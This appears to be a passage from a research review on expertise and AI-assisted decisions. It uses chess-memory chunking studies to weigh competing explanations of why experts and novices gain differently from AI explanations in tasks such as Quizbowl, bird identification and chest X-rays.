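In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

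Chase and Simon concluded that the master stored familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, as single units. A player who can hold five items in memory will remember 20 pieces if each item is a chunk of four, but only five if each item is a single piece. Players also put some pieces down in quick succession and paused longer before others, and Chase and Simon proposed that pauses of more than two seconds marked the boundaries between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the experiment, confirmed this pattern and found that masters' chunks were larger than Chase and Simon had estimated. Later research found that experts keep a small advantage with random positions, probably because a few familiar chunks occur by chance.

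If experts in other fields also see cases in chunks, they should be able to compare two cases quickly and recognise which similarities matter. A radiologist might notice at once that two X-rays show the same disease, while a beginner notices that both patients have broad shoulders. Highlighting the important parts of an X-ray should help the beginner more, because the radiologist already looks in the right places.

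However, remembering patterns is different from remembering cases. In another test, Chase and Simon's chess master recognised four of nine positions from published games, but recalled only slightly more of the pieces in those four (83%) than in the others (79%). *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) notes that medical students sometimes remember specific cases better than experienced doctors do. Experts may already have learned the general lesson from thousands of cases, so seeing four more may add little.

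The way software selects examples could also remove the experts' advantage. Cases that the model represents as similar could look as disorganised to a radiologist as the random positions did to the chess master. Researchers could test this by showing experts and novices some cases that software chose and others that specialists chose. If stored patterns matter, the specialists' choices should help experts more than novices.

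The experiments on AI advice contain little direct evidence of chunks. Ford and Keane found that people were much better at spotting misread numerals in a familiar script, as the chunking account predicts. But familiarity may have helped people read the numeral rather than compare it with the examples. Experienced dermatologists looked at fewer points on an image, as people who see larger patterns probably would, but they gained no more or less from explanations than their less experienced colleagues.

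### Which results separate the accounts

Some of the remaining results fit one account much better than another, but most fit at least two or have an alternative explanation.

| Result | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Quizbowl: passages were best for novices and highlights for experts | Checking, expertise reversal | Room to improve, stored patterns |
| Quizbowl: only experts gained extra from having both | Checking, stored patterns | Expertise reversal |
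| Birds: examples moved experts towards right advice, and descriptions moved non-experts | Stored patterns, possibly checking | Expertise reversal |
| Chest X-rays: the odds ratio in favour of boxes over typical cases was the same for both groups | Room to improve | Checking, stored patterns |
| Feature contributions helped people judge reoffending but not forest cover | Checking | Expertise reversal |
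| Tutors followed less advice than non-tutors, whether it was right or wrong | None of the four | Room to improve |

The Quizbowl ranking counts against the room-to-improve explanation because highlights and passages each helped both groups. In the numerical model, explanations help only people who are less accurate than the AI, and the more persuasive form is better for all of them. Experts could benefit more from one form and novices from the other only if the two groups found different forms more persuasive, and the arithmetic alone can't explain why they would.

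The result for highlights and passages together is the strongest evidence against expertise reversal, because experts benefited from the extra material that should have burdened them. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that it overloaded novices instead. This is compatible with Kalyuga's description of working memory, since novices have to process more of the material piece by piece, but their explanation still contradicts the prediction that additional guidance hurts experts rather than novices.

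The ability to check explanations could account for both crossovers, even though they run in opposite directions. Novices could match the wording of a Quizbowl passage to the question, but they had no text to match in unlabelled photographs of birds. On this view, an explanation's effect depends on whether a person knows enough to check it, and either form can be easy or hard to check. However, almost any result will fit this account if researchers decide afterwards how easy each explanation was to check. They could avoid this by first testing how well experts and novices pick out faulty explanations, then using those scores to predict which form would help each group in a separate experiment.

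Other differences between groups can look like effects of expertise. The tutors, for example, were no more accurate than the non-tutors without the AI, so they had as much to gain from its advice, but they seem to have been less willing to follow it.
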